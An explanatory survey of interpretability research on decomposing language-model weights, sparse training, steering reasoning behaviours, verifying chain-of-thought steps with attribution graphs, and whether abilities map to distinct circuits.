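Bushnaq and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The model used about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 were necessary at each token. To check for splitting, they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original. The number in use, counted slightly differently, stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas transcoders used nearly all their available features. In a small one-layer transcoder, 57% of the features had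 more than one close match in a larger version, compared with 2.7% for VPD.

The number of parts is stable, but the parts themselves vary across random seeds. VPD's writing directions had an average similarity of 0.48 between seeds and its reading directions 0.52, well below the 0.81 for ordinary one-layer transcoders. The comparison is a little unfair because VPD trains on the model's final output, and transcoders that did the same scored 0.44 or lower. Even so, VPD seems to have solved splitting without finding a unique set of parts. Bushnaq and colleagues think there may be a space of equally good decompositions.

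Their circuits also suggest that simple explanations can leave out a lot. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. With masks set exactly to the necessity scores, six subcomponents were enough to raise this to 0.895. They formed two paths, one carrying "female" forward from "princess" and the other using the verb "lost" to predict a pronoun. But when the team searched for damaging masks on everything outside those six, the probability fell below 0.0005. The six had produced "her" partly because the original masks had switched off parts of the model that make other words more likely. A circuit built to withstand damaging masks needed 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still dropped to 0.443.

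VPD is attractive for tracing reasoning mainly because it treats attention and MLPs alike. Its attention subcomponents usually span several heads, so it can describe an operation that no single head performs. It is attractive for work on style because researchers can edit the weights directly. The team changed the writing direction of one subcomponent so that the model completed emoticons with the "o" of a surprised face. This is a very small stylistic habit, and the researchers say they picked an easy case. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects.

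The decomposition is also far from exact. With only the necessary subcomponents switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 12% of its training. The decomposition failed under a longer search for damaging masks. The KL divergence from the original model's predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 search steps to 40 after 320.

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, adapted the idea to larger models by tying each piece of the weights to an activation feature. Their method, ASPD, approximates the output of a matrix as

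ŷ = Σ_c g_c (v_c · x) u_c

where g_c is 1 if feature c of a jointly trained sparse autoencoder is active and 0 otherwise. Training compares ŷ with the matrix's real output, so the error signal does not have to pass through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix in each of three models, the largest being Qwen-3-8B. In one test, they gave a language model four examples that activate a component and one that belongs to another component, and asked it to find the odd one out. For components from Gemma 2 2B, it succeeded 62% of the time with ASPD and 20%, no better than chance, with VPD. VPD's components had done well on a similar test in Bushnaq and colleagues' small model, so VPD's low score here probably reflects the difficulty of scaling it up.

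ASPD also split the heads of the name circuit in GPT-2 Small into smaller components. To find connections between them, Cao and colleagues used a score much like the virtual weights between transcoder features, adjusted for how strongly two components are active together. Without any labels from the known circuit, they recovered components that detect the repeated name, suppress it and copy the other one. For a reasoning circuit, this method could identify which part of a head's weights matters, rather than only which head.

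ASPD gains scale but may lose VPD's protection against splitting. That protection comes from tests with partly switched-off components, which Cao and colleagues left out because the tests had mixed or negative effects in their experiments. Since ASPD takes its on-off switches from a sparse autoencoder, it may well inherit the autoencoder's dependence on size and seed.

### Describing operations

Another option is to keep imitating the MLP from outside but use larger building blocks. Anthropic proposed sparse mixtures of linear transforms (MOLT) in July 2025 as a new kind of transcoder. The general form is

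ŷ = Σ_t φ(e_t · x − b_t) U_t V_t x

The vector e_t and threshold b_t determine when transform t is active, φ sets negative values to zero, and the matrices U_t and V_t determine what the transform does to the input x. A transform can add a different vector for each input, whereas an ordinary transcoder feature always adds the same vector, scaled up or down.

To map states to their capitals, such as Texas to Austin, a transcoder may need a separate feature for each state. In principle, one transform could be active whenever the model needs a capital and map each state's direction to its capital's direction. The graph would then contain the operation "state to capital" instead of a list of individual state-capital pairs. A transform for formal style might similarly map "kids" to "children" and "buy" to "purchase". These examples illustrate what transforms could do, but a trained mixture may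 not divide the work so neatly.

Fewer active parts would not necessarily make an explanation simpler, because each part can contain more numbers. In a residual stream with 1,000 dimensions, a transcoder feature has about 2,000 numbers, while a transform with an inner dimension of 10 has over 20,000. At an inner dimension of 1, the product U_t V_t becomes a single writing direction times a single reading direction, and the transform looks much like one of ASPD's components. However, ASPD's components reconstruct a real weight matrix, whereas the mixture replaces a whole MLP. Bushnaq and colleagues object to such replacements because they have a different mathematical form from the original network, which makes it hard to relate their parts to the network's weights.

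### Training models that are easier to split

All these methods are attempts to untangle a model after training. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, instead changed the training so that there would be less to untangle. After every update, their procedure keeps only the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100% and falls steadily, usually over the first half of training, to as little as one in 1,000. The procedure also allows only about one in four activations to be nonzero. Each neuron can then read from and write to only a few channels, which makes it harder to spread one concept over many of them.

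The team trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quote. For each task, they used learned masks to find the smallest set of neurons and channels that reached a target loss, with everything else fixed at its average activation. On average, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model (one with almost all weights nonzero) that predicted text equally well.

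The circuits passed tests of both sufficiency and necessity. The model could still do each task with only that task's circuit intact, and ablating the circuit's few nodes severely damaged performance. Gao and colleagues note that replacing activations with averages is an imperfect test and that full confidence would require something like causal scrubbing.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in an early MLP detects quotation marks, and another is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and the second's to copy its type.

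The evidence of understanding is stronger for a circuit that handles nested lists, because Gao and colleagues could predict when it would fail. The circuit estimates nesting depth by averaging an "open bracket" signal over the whole context, so they expected a very long list to dilute the average and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

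For a fixed total number of weights, setting more of them to zero makes the model easier to interpret but worse at predicting text. Making the model wider while holding the number of nonzero weights constant improves both. But a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as a dense one of similar ability, for both training and use. The team also found it hard to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect sparse models ever to match frontier models.

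Most of the surviving weights are also hard to explain one by one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. They then removed the weight everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule passed if it recovered at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight everywhere, and if the opposite rule recovered no more than 25%. On new text, rules passed for 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled in Gao and colleagues' code model. In another pair of models, rules passed for 9.6% of weights in the sparse model and 1.5% in its dense counterpart. In Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model, they passed for 0.4%. Even the rules that passed describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

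To learn about existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small "bridge" networks that translate activations between them at every layer. Changing the quote-type channel in the sparse model and translating the change to the dense model made the dense model much more likely to output a single quote. A similar experiment on predicting a colon had a weaker effect.

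Choosing between two kinds of quotation mark is much simpler than solving a word problem or imitating an author. For reasoning or style, the most realistic approach may be to train a bridged sparse model only on a narrow range of text, as Gao and colleagues suggest for deception and refusal. A researcher could use formal letters, for example. The resulting circuit would be easier to read, but it would explain the dense model only as far as the bridges translate correctly.

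Sparse attention is a compromise that takes less compute than weight-sparse training. Barez and colleagues group both under interpretability by design. Draye and colleagues (2026) continue training already trained models with a penalty on connections between token positions, while keeping their loss close to its original value. They report that the models kept their performance with well under 1% of their attention connections, and that circuits for particular tasks shrank considerably.

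This could help most with reasoning over long texts. In a text of 1,000 tokens, a single head has 500,500 pairs of positions it could connect, and attribution graphs usually leave the strength of each connection unexplained. With only a few connections left, a researcher could investigate why the head made each one. The MLPs would be as tangled as before, though, and the extra training may have changed the mechanism the researcher wanted to explain.

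## How is reasoning that runs over many written steps traced?

An attribution graph explains one token, but a reasoning model (a language model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers) can produce thousands for a single problem. Tracing each one would give thousands of graphs without showing how they fit together. Researchers therefore divide the text into sentences or steps, then look for the mechanism behind each kind of step or for connections between steps.

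### Sorting sentences by what they do

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, June 2025) divides written reasoning into six behaviours: setting up the problem, deducing, adding outside knowledge, testing an example, expressing uncertainty, and backtracking, which means dropping the current approach and trying another. The team studied distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, smaller models that learned to reason from R1, and had GPT-4o label every sentence.

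On 100 tasks, five distilled models wrote an average of 27.6 sentences, compared with 14.4 for five ordinary models. Both groups spent similar shares of their text on setting up and deducing, but the distilled models backtracked, expressed uncertainty and tested examples more. Venhoff and colleagues therefore left out setting up and deducing, and looked for steering vectors for the other four behaviours.

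They used 500 tasks and three distilled models with 1.5, 8 and 14 billion parameters. Each behaviour's vector was the usual difference between average activations, here between the labelled passages and the whole dataset. They included the token just before each passage because that is where the model switches to the new behaviour. To choose a layer, they used the gradient estimate from edge attribution to predict how much adding the vector would change the next token. The estimates peaked in the middle layers, and for the 8-billion-parameter model they chose layer 12 of 32 for all four behaviours.

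On 50 new tasks, adding a vector made its behaviour more common, and subtracting the vector made the behaviour less common. The vectors can therefore control how often a behaviour appears, but the test did not measure whether the behaviour helped.

### A direction that only the reasoning model uses

In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (July 2025), Ward, Lin and colleagues investigated where the backtracking direction comes from. They compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with Llama-3.1-8B, the base model DeepSeek made it from. They ran both models on the same 300 texts, all written by the distilled model, and computed a backtracking vector from each model's activations. The vectors worked best when the activations came from layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before the backtracking began, which is usually the start of the previous sentence.

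Adding the base model's vector to the distilled model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, about as often as adding its own vector did. The two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.74. Neither vector had this effect on the base model. The base model therefore already represents something that the distilled model uses as a cue to backtrack, and training must have created or strengthened whatever responds to that cue.

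When Ward and colleagues projected the vector directly onto the output vocabulary, it did not favour "wait" or "but", so it does more than push the model towards the word "wait". Vectors for deduction and for setting up a problem had much weaker effects on backtracking. Random noise also had some effect, which the team did not explain.

The direction is also present throughout the text, and it doesn't track backtracking closely. The model sometimes backtracks without it and doesn't always backtrack when the direction is strong. Ward and colleagues suspect it is one of several signals that act together. They studied only one pair of models.

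### Lending the base model a sense of timing

If the base model already has some of the abilities needed for reasoning, steering its internal activations might bring out some of a reasoning model's skill. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) built hybrid models to test how much. They first released the work in October 2025 and later extended it to nine pairs of models.

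Their sparse autoencoders took the average activation of a whole sentence as input and had only 5 to 15 features in the final versions, so each feature stands for a broad kind of step. These small dictionaries were much more stable than the large ones in the previous section. In five training runs with different random seeds, 93% of one dictionary's features had a close match in another run.

The team then trained one steering vector per feature for the base model. To write a text, the hybrid works as follows:

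1. Both models predict the next token. If they agree, the hybrid writes that token.
2. If they disagree, the sparse autoencoder reads the reasoning model's activation and picks the most active kind of step.
3. The software adds the matching vector to the base model's activations, at a strength set by a small trained network.
4. The base model then chooses the token.

The score is the share of the accuracy gap between the base model and the reasoning model that the hybrid closes:

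recovery = (hybrid − base) / (reasoning − base)

Some of the reasoning models were trained with reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for its own successful attempts. Others were trained by distillation, on examples of a stronger model's reasoning. The table shows accuracy on MATH500, a set of mathematics problems.

| Base model | Reasoning model | Training | Base | Hybrid | Reasoning | Recovery |
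|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | ORZ-0.5B | RL | 27.3% | 36.2% | 36.6% | 95% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ORZ-7B | RL | 63.9% | 75.7% | 87.6% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | ORZ-32B | RL | 61.1% | 81.8% | 95.8% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | R1-Distill-32B | Distillation | 61.0% | 66.4% | 97.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | QwQ-32B | Both | 60.9% | 66.3% | 98.3% | 14% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | R1-Distill-8B | Distillation | 32.3% | 33.1% | 94.0% | 1% |

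Across three sets of mathematics problems, the hybrids recovered an average of 76% of the gap for the RL models. Venhoff and colleagues report 11% for distilled models, but this matches their results only if QwQ-32B is counted as distilled. The four purely distilled models average about 8%. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that RL mostly teaches a model when to use reasoning skills it already has, while distillation also changes the skills themselves.

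The 76% figure is slightly inflated because it includes the smallest model, where the MATH500 gap was only nine percentage points. For the 7- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, the hybrids recovered between 49% and 60% of the gap on the two harder problem sets. The three hybrids built on Qwen2.5-32B are a better comparison because they share a base model, and among them the RL hybrid did far better than the other two.

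Even full recovery wouldn't prove that the base model can reason by itself, because the reasoning model runs alongside it throughout, marks every place where the two would write different tokens, and determines the kind of step to steer towards. Venhoff and colleagues also trained the vectors and their strengths to make the base model produce the reasoning model's tokens at exactly those places. Their result shows that a handful of vectors can often switch the base model to the reasoning model's choice, but not how the base model carries out the step or how the reasoning model works out that a step is due.

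The kind of step and the steering direction both matter, however. For the 1.5- and 32-billion-parameter RL models, the full method recovered about 77% of the gap on two problem sets. Choosing the kind of step at random reduced this to 20–28%, and random directions made the hybrids worse than the base models. The RL hybrids steered only 5–12% of tokens.

The low score for distilled models could mean that distillation adds new mechanisms, or that the search for vectors failed. Ward and colleagues' result favours the first explanation for Llama-3.1-8B. They found a backtracking direction in that model but could not use it to make the model backtrack. The hybrid built from the same pair also recovered almost nothing.

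### Reasoning, or the words that go with it?

A sentence category is useful only if it identifies a kind of computation rather than a turn of phrase. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested features that are more active on reasoning than on other text. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, 45% to 90% of these features became active when the researchers inserted a few tokens associated with them into text without reasoning.

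The remaining features depended more on context. For those, a language model wrote non-reasoning passages that activated the features and paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate them. Contrasting reasoning with ordinary text is therefore a poor way to find reasoning features, because the two also differ in vocabulary. Ward and colleagues' vocabulary check rules out the crudest version of this mistake for their vector, but they still measured backtracking by counting "wait" and "hmm".

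Backtracking may be too broad a category. In *The Shape of Overthinking*, Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026) studied 6,000 solutions by Qwen3-8B to problems from the AIME mathematics competition. Isolated early corrections were often compatible with a right answer. Wrong answers more often had serious backtracking that continued and clustered late in the text. A single backtracking vector averages over both patterns, which might have different causes.

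Some researchers look instead for a direction that separates correct reasoning from incorrect reasoning. *COMPASS* (October 2026) found that many attention heads contain information about whether reasoning is correct, but that changing this information alters the model's answer in only a few heads. *ChainSearch*, from the same month, reported that steering heads along correctness directions did not reliably improve performance on a synthetic search task. Steering all 22 available heads with one type of direction improved 3 outcomes and worsened 7. The two findings are compatible because a head can affect the answer without making it more accurate.

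### Checking a step by its graph

Attribution graphs show a single step in more detail. In October 2025, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) used them in a method for detecting mistakes called Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), described in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They chose Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which is not a reasoning model, because a reasoning model's backtracking and search would make each step harder to isolate.

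CRV uses transcoders to build an attribution graph for each written step, then summarises the graph as a list of numbers. Some numbers measure the graph's shape, such as how densely its nodes connect. Others measure how active and influential features are, or how confident the model is in its output. A classifier learns from labelled steps which values are associated with mistakes.

The main measure was AUROC, the chance that the classifier gives a randomly chosen wrong step a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing would score 50%. The baselines used the output probabilities or simpler summaries of the activations. GSM8K is a set of school-level word problems.

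| Task | Best baseline | CRV | Correct steps flagged when CRV catches 95% of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 58.8% | 75.9% | 79% |
| Arithmetic | 76.5% | 92.5% | 37% |
| GSM8K | 62.6% | 70.2% | 80% |

CRV beat every baseline, so the graphs contain information about errors. But it is far from usable as a checker for word problems, because catching nearly all the mistakes would also mean flagging four out of five correct steps. Another language model produced the GSM8K labels, although the researchers reviewed many of them by hand.

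The shape of the graph mattered least. On arithmetic, leaving out the numbers that describe connections lowered the score from 92.5% to 90.9%, while leaving out those for activation and influence lowered it to 88.3%.

The signs of error also differed between tasks. On GSM8K, a classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0%, below the best baseline, and one trained on Boolean logic scored 44.4%, worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together brought the GSM8K score back up to 70.6%. One classifier can therefore learn to detect several kinds of failure, but this result isn't evidence that bad reasoning has the same signs in every task.

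Zhao and colleagues used a graph to correct a model's arithmetic mistake. Asked for 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model worked out 5 + 9 = 14 and then multiplied by 7 too early. The graph contained an unusually active feature for multiplication in the last layer. When they switched this feature off, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the right answer, 147. This shows that the feature helped to produce the wrong step, but a feature so close to the output may only have passed on an earlier error. In another case, they corrected an error by strengthening a feature.

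### Following an answer back through the text

CRV examines each step separately. *GraphGhost* (Dai, Long and colleagues, 2025) connects the graphs of different tokens. It starts with the final answer and uses transcoders to find the earlier tokens that contributed to it. If the model wrote any of those tokens, the method traces them too, until only tokens from the question are left. It then merges all the graphs into one.

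In an example from Qwen3-0.6B, the merged graph led from the digits of the answer, 14, to an equals sign, to numbers in the written reasoning and to the 30 and 28 in the question. Dai and colleagues also combined the graphs for many problems to look for recurring patterns across six datasets of mathematics, logic and science questions. They studied five models with up to 8 billion parameters, including two distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

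GraphGhost tested its method by keeping only the tokens the method had selected and checking whether the model still gave the same answer. For any number of tokens kept, the method did better than random selection or selection by attention weights. Its advantage was largest on mathematics, where selection by attention weights did about as well as random selection.

The researchers also silenced individual nodes, each of which is a particular token at a particular layer. Silencing one of the ten most important nodes changed the answer 58% of the time on average in Qwen3-0.6B and 28% in Llama 8B. For the next ten nodes, the figures were 38% and 25%. Silencing the most influential node in Qwen3-0.6B, the space character at layer 27, changed 97% of answers. If the numbering starts at zero, this is the last of the model's 28 layers, so silencing the node interferes with the output almost directly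 and may reveal little about reasoning.

Other effects were stranger. Silencing "the" at layer 20 made the model switch to Chinese partway through an answer about the lungs. Silencing the full stop at layer 25 made it start a new sentence with "So" and correct a total of 19 crayons to 17. These examples show that ordinary words and punctuation can influence the course of a solution, but it's hard to say which reasoning step such a node represents.

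The merged graph for a single problem shows only whether a connection exists, not how strong it is, so a weak link looks the same as an essential one. An error in one token's graph can also misdirect the search. The method is slow as well. Tracing one solution took between half an hour and three hours on an Nvidia H200 processor.

### Comparing the computation with the written reasons

A chain of thought can be correct and still misdescribe how the model reached its answer, as when Haiku described the school method of addition. CRV checks whether a step is right. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, May 2026) presents CIE-Scorer, a system meant to detect whether the reasoning is faithful, meaning that it reflects the model's actual process.

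To save time, CIE-Scorer traces only a few tokens per sentence. It favours tokens where the model was uncertain and where a different word would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came next. It traced 62% to 69% fewer tokens than CRV and needed roughly half the memory.

A neural network compresses each sentence's attribution graph into a vector x. The system also averages the model's layer-15 activations over the sentence to get a second vector, x′. It links the sentences in each set according to their order and similarity, which gives an internal graph with link strengths A and an external one with link strengths A′. The distance between the two graphs is

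min over π of Σ πᵢₖ πⱼₗ [ α(Aᵢⱼ − A′ₖₗ)² + (1 − α)‖xᵢ − x′ₖ‖² ]

Here π matches the sentences of one graph to those of the other. The first term in the brackets measures how much the links differ, and the second measures how much the contents differ. α sets the balance between the two terms. Training makes the distance small for reasoning that people labelled faithful and large for reasoning they labelled unfaithful.

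The table gives the accuracy on reasoning by Llama 3.1 8B Instruct:

| Dataset | Best method without circuits | CRV | CIE-Scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic-QA | 57.5% | ran out of memory | 69.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 67.8% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| AQuA (mathematics) | 73.7% | 63.0% | 77.0% |
| HLE-Bio (biology) | 70.2% | ran out of memory | 78.0% |

Some of the details are unreliable. Shen and colleagues report a 5.4-point improvement on AQuA, but one of their tables implies 3.3, and they seem to have swapped the results for AQuA and HLE-Bio in another. On Logic-QA, F1, which balances missed cases against false alarms, improved by only 1.4 points.

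These detectors transferred between datasets better than CRV did, though unevenly. On Logic-QA, a detector trained on TruthfulQA reached 90% of the F1 score of one trained on Logic-QA itself. Most transfers to or from AQuA kept less than half of the score, so mathematical reasoning again looked different.

The larger problem is that nobody knows the model's true process for these examples. The human labels rest on signs that people can observe, such as reasons that seem to justify an answer chosen in advance. The "external" graph also comes from the model's activations, not from the text, and training can adjust both graphs to fit the labels. High accuracy therefore shows that the system can predict human judgements of faithfulness. Testing whether the internal graph correctly describes the model's reasoning would require a separate experiment, for instance on models with a known hidden shortcut.

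### When the text is part of the mechanism

Suppose a model writes "5 + 9 = 14" and later "14 + 7 = 21". A graph for the 21 may lead back to the written 14, but it treats that 14 as an input, so explaining how the model produced the 14 takes another graph. The software picked the tokens in between, and a different pick might have changed the steps that followed.

The connection between the two sentences also depends on attention, which most attribution graphs explain least well. Attention heads read the residual stream at earlier positions, which contains more information than the written words. The sentence "5 + 9 = 14" may affect the later one because it states the number 14, or because the model computed something else while processing it.

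*Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (2026) found that the first tokens of a model's solution depend mostly on the prompt, while later ones depend increasingly on what the model has already written. A complete account of the reasoning therefore needs both graphs of the computation behind individual tokens and a map of how sentences depend on each other.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, supply a way to draw such a map. Their method, AttriCoT, deletes one sentence at a time and measures how the probability of every later sentence changes. It fits the equation

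log P(sentence t) ≈ γₜ + Σ βᵢₜ · presentᵢ

where the log probability is an average per token and presentᵢ is 1 if the earlier sentence i is there and 0 if it has been deleted. For example, if deleting sentence 3 lowers the value for sentence 7 from −0.4 to −1.1, then β₃₇ is 0.7. A text of 50 sentences needs only about 50 extra runs, plus one for each sentence in the question, to estimate all the connections.

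Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. It was better than an earlier method, which masks one sentence at a time, at predicting which deletions would matter most. On GSM8K, the improvement was up to 15% to 30%, depending on the model. The map applies only to the text as written. If a sentence had been missing from the start, the model might have filled the gap in its next sentence and reached the same answer. Checking this requires generating many new continuations, which takes much more compute. AttriCoT also treats the model as a black box, so it can show, for example, that sentence 7 depends on sentence 3, but not which heads or features are responsible.

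A post on the Alignment Forum, *circuit discovery through chain of thought using policy gradients*, proposes a way to connect the two levels. Ordinary gradients cannot pass through a randomly chosen token, but the probability of choosing it does change smoothly. If z is a mask on a connection inside the model and F is a score for the finished text, then

∂E[F]/∂z = E[ F · Σₜ ∂ log P(token t)/∂z ]

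where E is the average over many generated texts. This is the formula that reinforcement learning uses to train models, applied to the masks instead of the weights. If F also depends directly on the masks, the gradient needs a second term, which the post leaves out.

For example, suppose writing "wait" raises the chance of a right answer from 50% to 80%, and a certain connection makes "wait" 10 percentage points more likely. The connection then adds 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03, or three percentage points, to the chance of a right answer. A graph for the answer token alone would miss this effect because it comes entirely through the text. The post's author had not implemented the method. A commenter worried that small changes early in a long text could have effects too erratic to estimate.

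*Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026) presents VTRACE, a method for models that reason about images. Earlier methods gave most of the credit for an answer to the model's own reasoning and too little to the parts of the image on which that reasoning relied. VTRACE adds up the influence along every direct and indirect path through the written tokens. If the image strongly affects sentence 1, which affects sentence 2, which affects the answer, the image gets credit for the whole chain. VTRACE still only scores each token or part of the image and doesn't identify the features or heads involved.

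Such scores also don't reliably separate good reasoning from bad. *TRAM* (2026) applied FlashTrace, an earlier method that traces back a limited number of steps, to two image-reading models with about 4 billion parameters. Correct and incorrect solutions didn't differ consistently in how much they depended on the image, but correct ones depended more on conclusions from the middle and later parts of the written reasoning.

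Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (August 2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, came closer to linking written steps to parts of the model. They ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on 32 word problems, with and without a chain of thought. They took each attention head's output at every token of the written reasoning and copied it into the run without reasoning, just before the answer. Copying any single head's output had little effect, but copying the outputs of a selected set of heads together made the model's predictions much more like those it gives after reasoning. Activations from a different problem's reasoning had a weaker effect, and random activations did not produce the improvement.

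Switching off one such set throughout the chain of thought reduced accuracy from 65.6% to zero, while switching off randomly chosen heads reduced it to 37.5%. In a stricter control, switching off heads selected for their sensitivity to random activations reduced accuracy to 12.5%, which is only four correct answers out of 32 problems.

The selected heads also mattered when the model had no reasoning to write. On bare sums such as "14 + 312 =", switching them off reduced accuracy from 34.4% to 9.4%, while switching off random heads made no difference. Dura and colleagues therefore describe the set as supporting reasoning rather than as a circuit for reasoning alone. Its heads also help the model calculate, keep the example in the prompt separate from the actual question, and put the answer in the right place.

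## Does each ability have a circuit of its own?

Abilities and circuits do not always match one to one. Several abilities share the heads that Dura and colleagues found, and the name task has several circuits. People chose categories like "arithmetic" and "reasoning", and nothing in training forces a model's parts to correspond to them.

### Several circuits for one ability

Adding two numbers looks like one ability, but Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, found about five families of circuits for it in Gemma 2 2B. Sun divided sums into 64 subtasks by the number of digits in each of the two numbers, from one to eight. For each subtask, Sun scored every edge in the model:

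c(e) = average of [ L(model without e) − L(full model) ]

where L is a measure of performance. Sun calls the full set of scores a soft circuit, because it ranks the edges instead of keeping some and deleting the rest. The rank correlation between two soft circuits is 1 if the edges have the same order of importance and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Circuit stability is the average correlation between pairs of subtasks. If there are several ways to divide the task, the lowest average counts.

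When Sun linked all subtasks with a correlation of at least 0.4, they formed a single group, so all the sums rely on some of the same parts. At a threshold of 0.6, several groups separated. For example, Gemma used different circuits depending on whether the longer number came first. For some lengths, the model's accuracy differed by more than 20 percentage points between the two orders, even though order doesn't affect the sum.

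Sun argues that stable circuits are a sign that a model will generalise, but judging stability requires knowing which subtasks should share a circuit. Brackets can't change the value of "not (not (True))", yet Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, used different circuits for such expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets lowered its accuracy by 40%. When an expression also contains "and", brackets can change the answer, so different circuits are appropriate. Phi-1.5 again used different circuits for these expressions, and its accuracy held steady. Unstable circuits and errors can therefore occur together, but these experiments don't show that the instability causes the errors.

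Asking two larger models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, for a chain of thought made their circuits more stable on questions about whether a statement about sport is plausible. But Sun had divided those questions into groups at random, so the groups weren't different subtasks. The scores may simply have become less noisy.

### Removing another task's circuit

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, from May 2026, measures both consistency (whether the same parts recur across prompts for one task) and specificity (whether they differ from the parts that matter for other tasks). The researchers used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic, the name task and school science questions, and five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the 10% of the model's parts with the highest EAP-IG scores as that prompt's circuit, Cᵢ. The task circuit S contains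 the parts that appear for at least half of the prompts. Then

consistency = average of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

To measure specificity, they set whole task circuits to zero and recorded the accuracy lost on new prompts:

specificity gap = loss from removing the task's own circuit − average loss from removing another task's circuit

Suppose that removing the addition circuit lowered accuracy on addition by 50 points, and removing one of the other circuits lowered it by 49 points on average. With a gap of only 1 point, the addition circuit would hardly be specific to addition.

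The researchers did all this twice, first with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and then with single MLP neurons:

| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Specificity gap | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |

Neither unit gave circuits that were both consistent and specific. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons. Addition was a partial exception at the level of heads and blocks. Removing only the parts of its circuit that were missing from another task's circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

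MLP blocks explain much of the overlap. Each prompt's circuit in Gemma 2 2B contains about 23 of the model's 234 attention heads and MLP blocks. In the two Gemma models, over 93% of the parts in the task circuits were MLP blocks. Each model has only 26 MLP blocks, so almost any two such circuits will share most of their parts, whatever the tasks. In Llama 3.2 3B, 17 parts appeared in all six task circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks.

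The circuit found for a task also depends on the attribution method. The researchers measured overlap as the number of parts in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. With EAP-IG, the circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. But the circuits that EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, found for the same task had an overlap of only 0.23. Changing the method therefore altered a circuit more than changing the task did, which makes it risky to compare circuits from different studies.

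### Language and arithmetic

In the human brain, the regions that respond to language seem largely separate from those that respond to arithmetic and other reasoning, although some neuroscientists dispute this. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, tested whether language models have a similar division. They compared "formal" tasks, which test whether the language is correct, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with "functional" tasks, which use language for something else, such as naming a capital or comparing years. They used five tasks of each kind and five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

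For each task, they kept just enough of the highest-scoring edges to recover 85% of the model's performance. This took 0.7% of all edges for verb agreement and 3% for a task about the colours of objects. They then measured the overlap between circuits and how well one task's circuit worked on another task when everything outside it was corrupted:

score = (m_C − m₀) / (m − m₀)

Here m is the full model's performance on the other task, m_C is the circuit's, and m₀ is the performance when the whole model is corrupted. The table gives the medians:

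| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task score |
|---|---|---|
| Both formal | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Both functional | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 or 0.05, depending on the direction |

The overlaps show no sign of a single language network. Two 100-edge circuits with an overlap of 0.11 share only about 20 edges, and pairs of formal tasks overlapped only slightly more than mixed pairs. The cross-task scores do separate the two groups of tasks, and did so more clearly when Hanna and colleagues repeated the analysis with whole parts or neurons instead of edges.

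They consider the cross-task score valid because it weights edges by importance, whereas overlap counts a trivial edge the same as an essential one. This is a good reason, but the scores are low even within a group. The median score between formal tasks is 0.11, which means that the circuit for one typically recovers only about a ninth of the model's performance on another, so the formal tasks mostly have separate circuits too.

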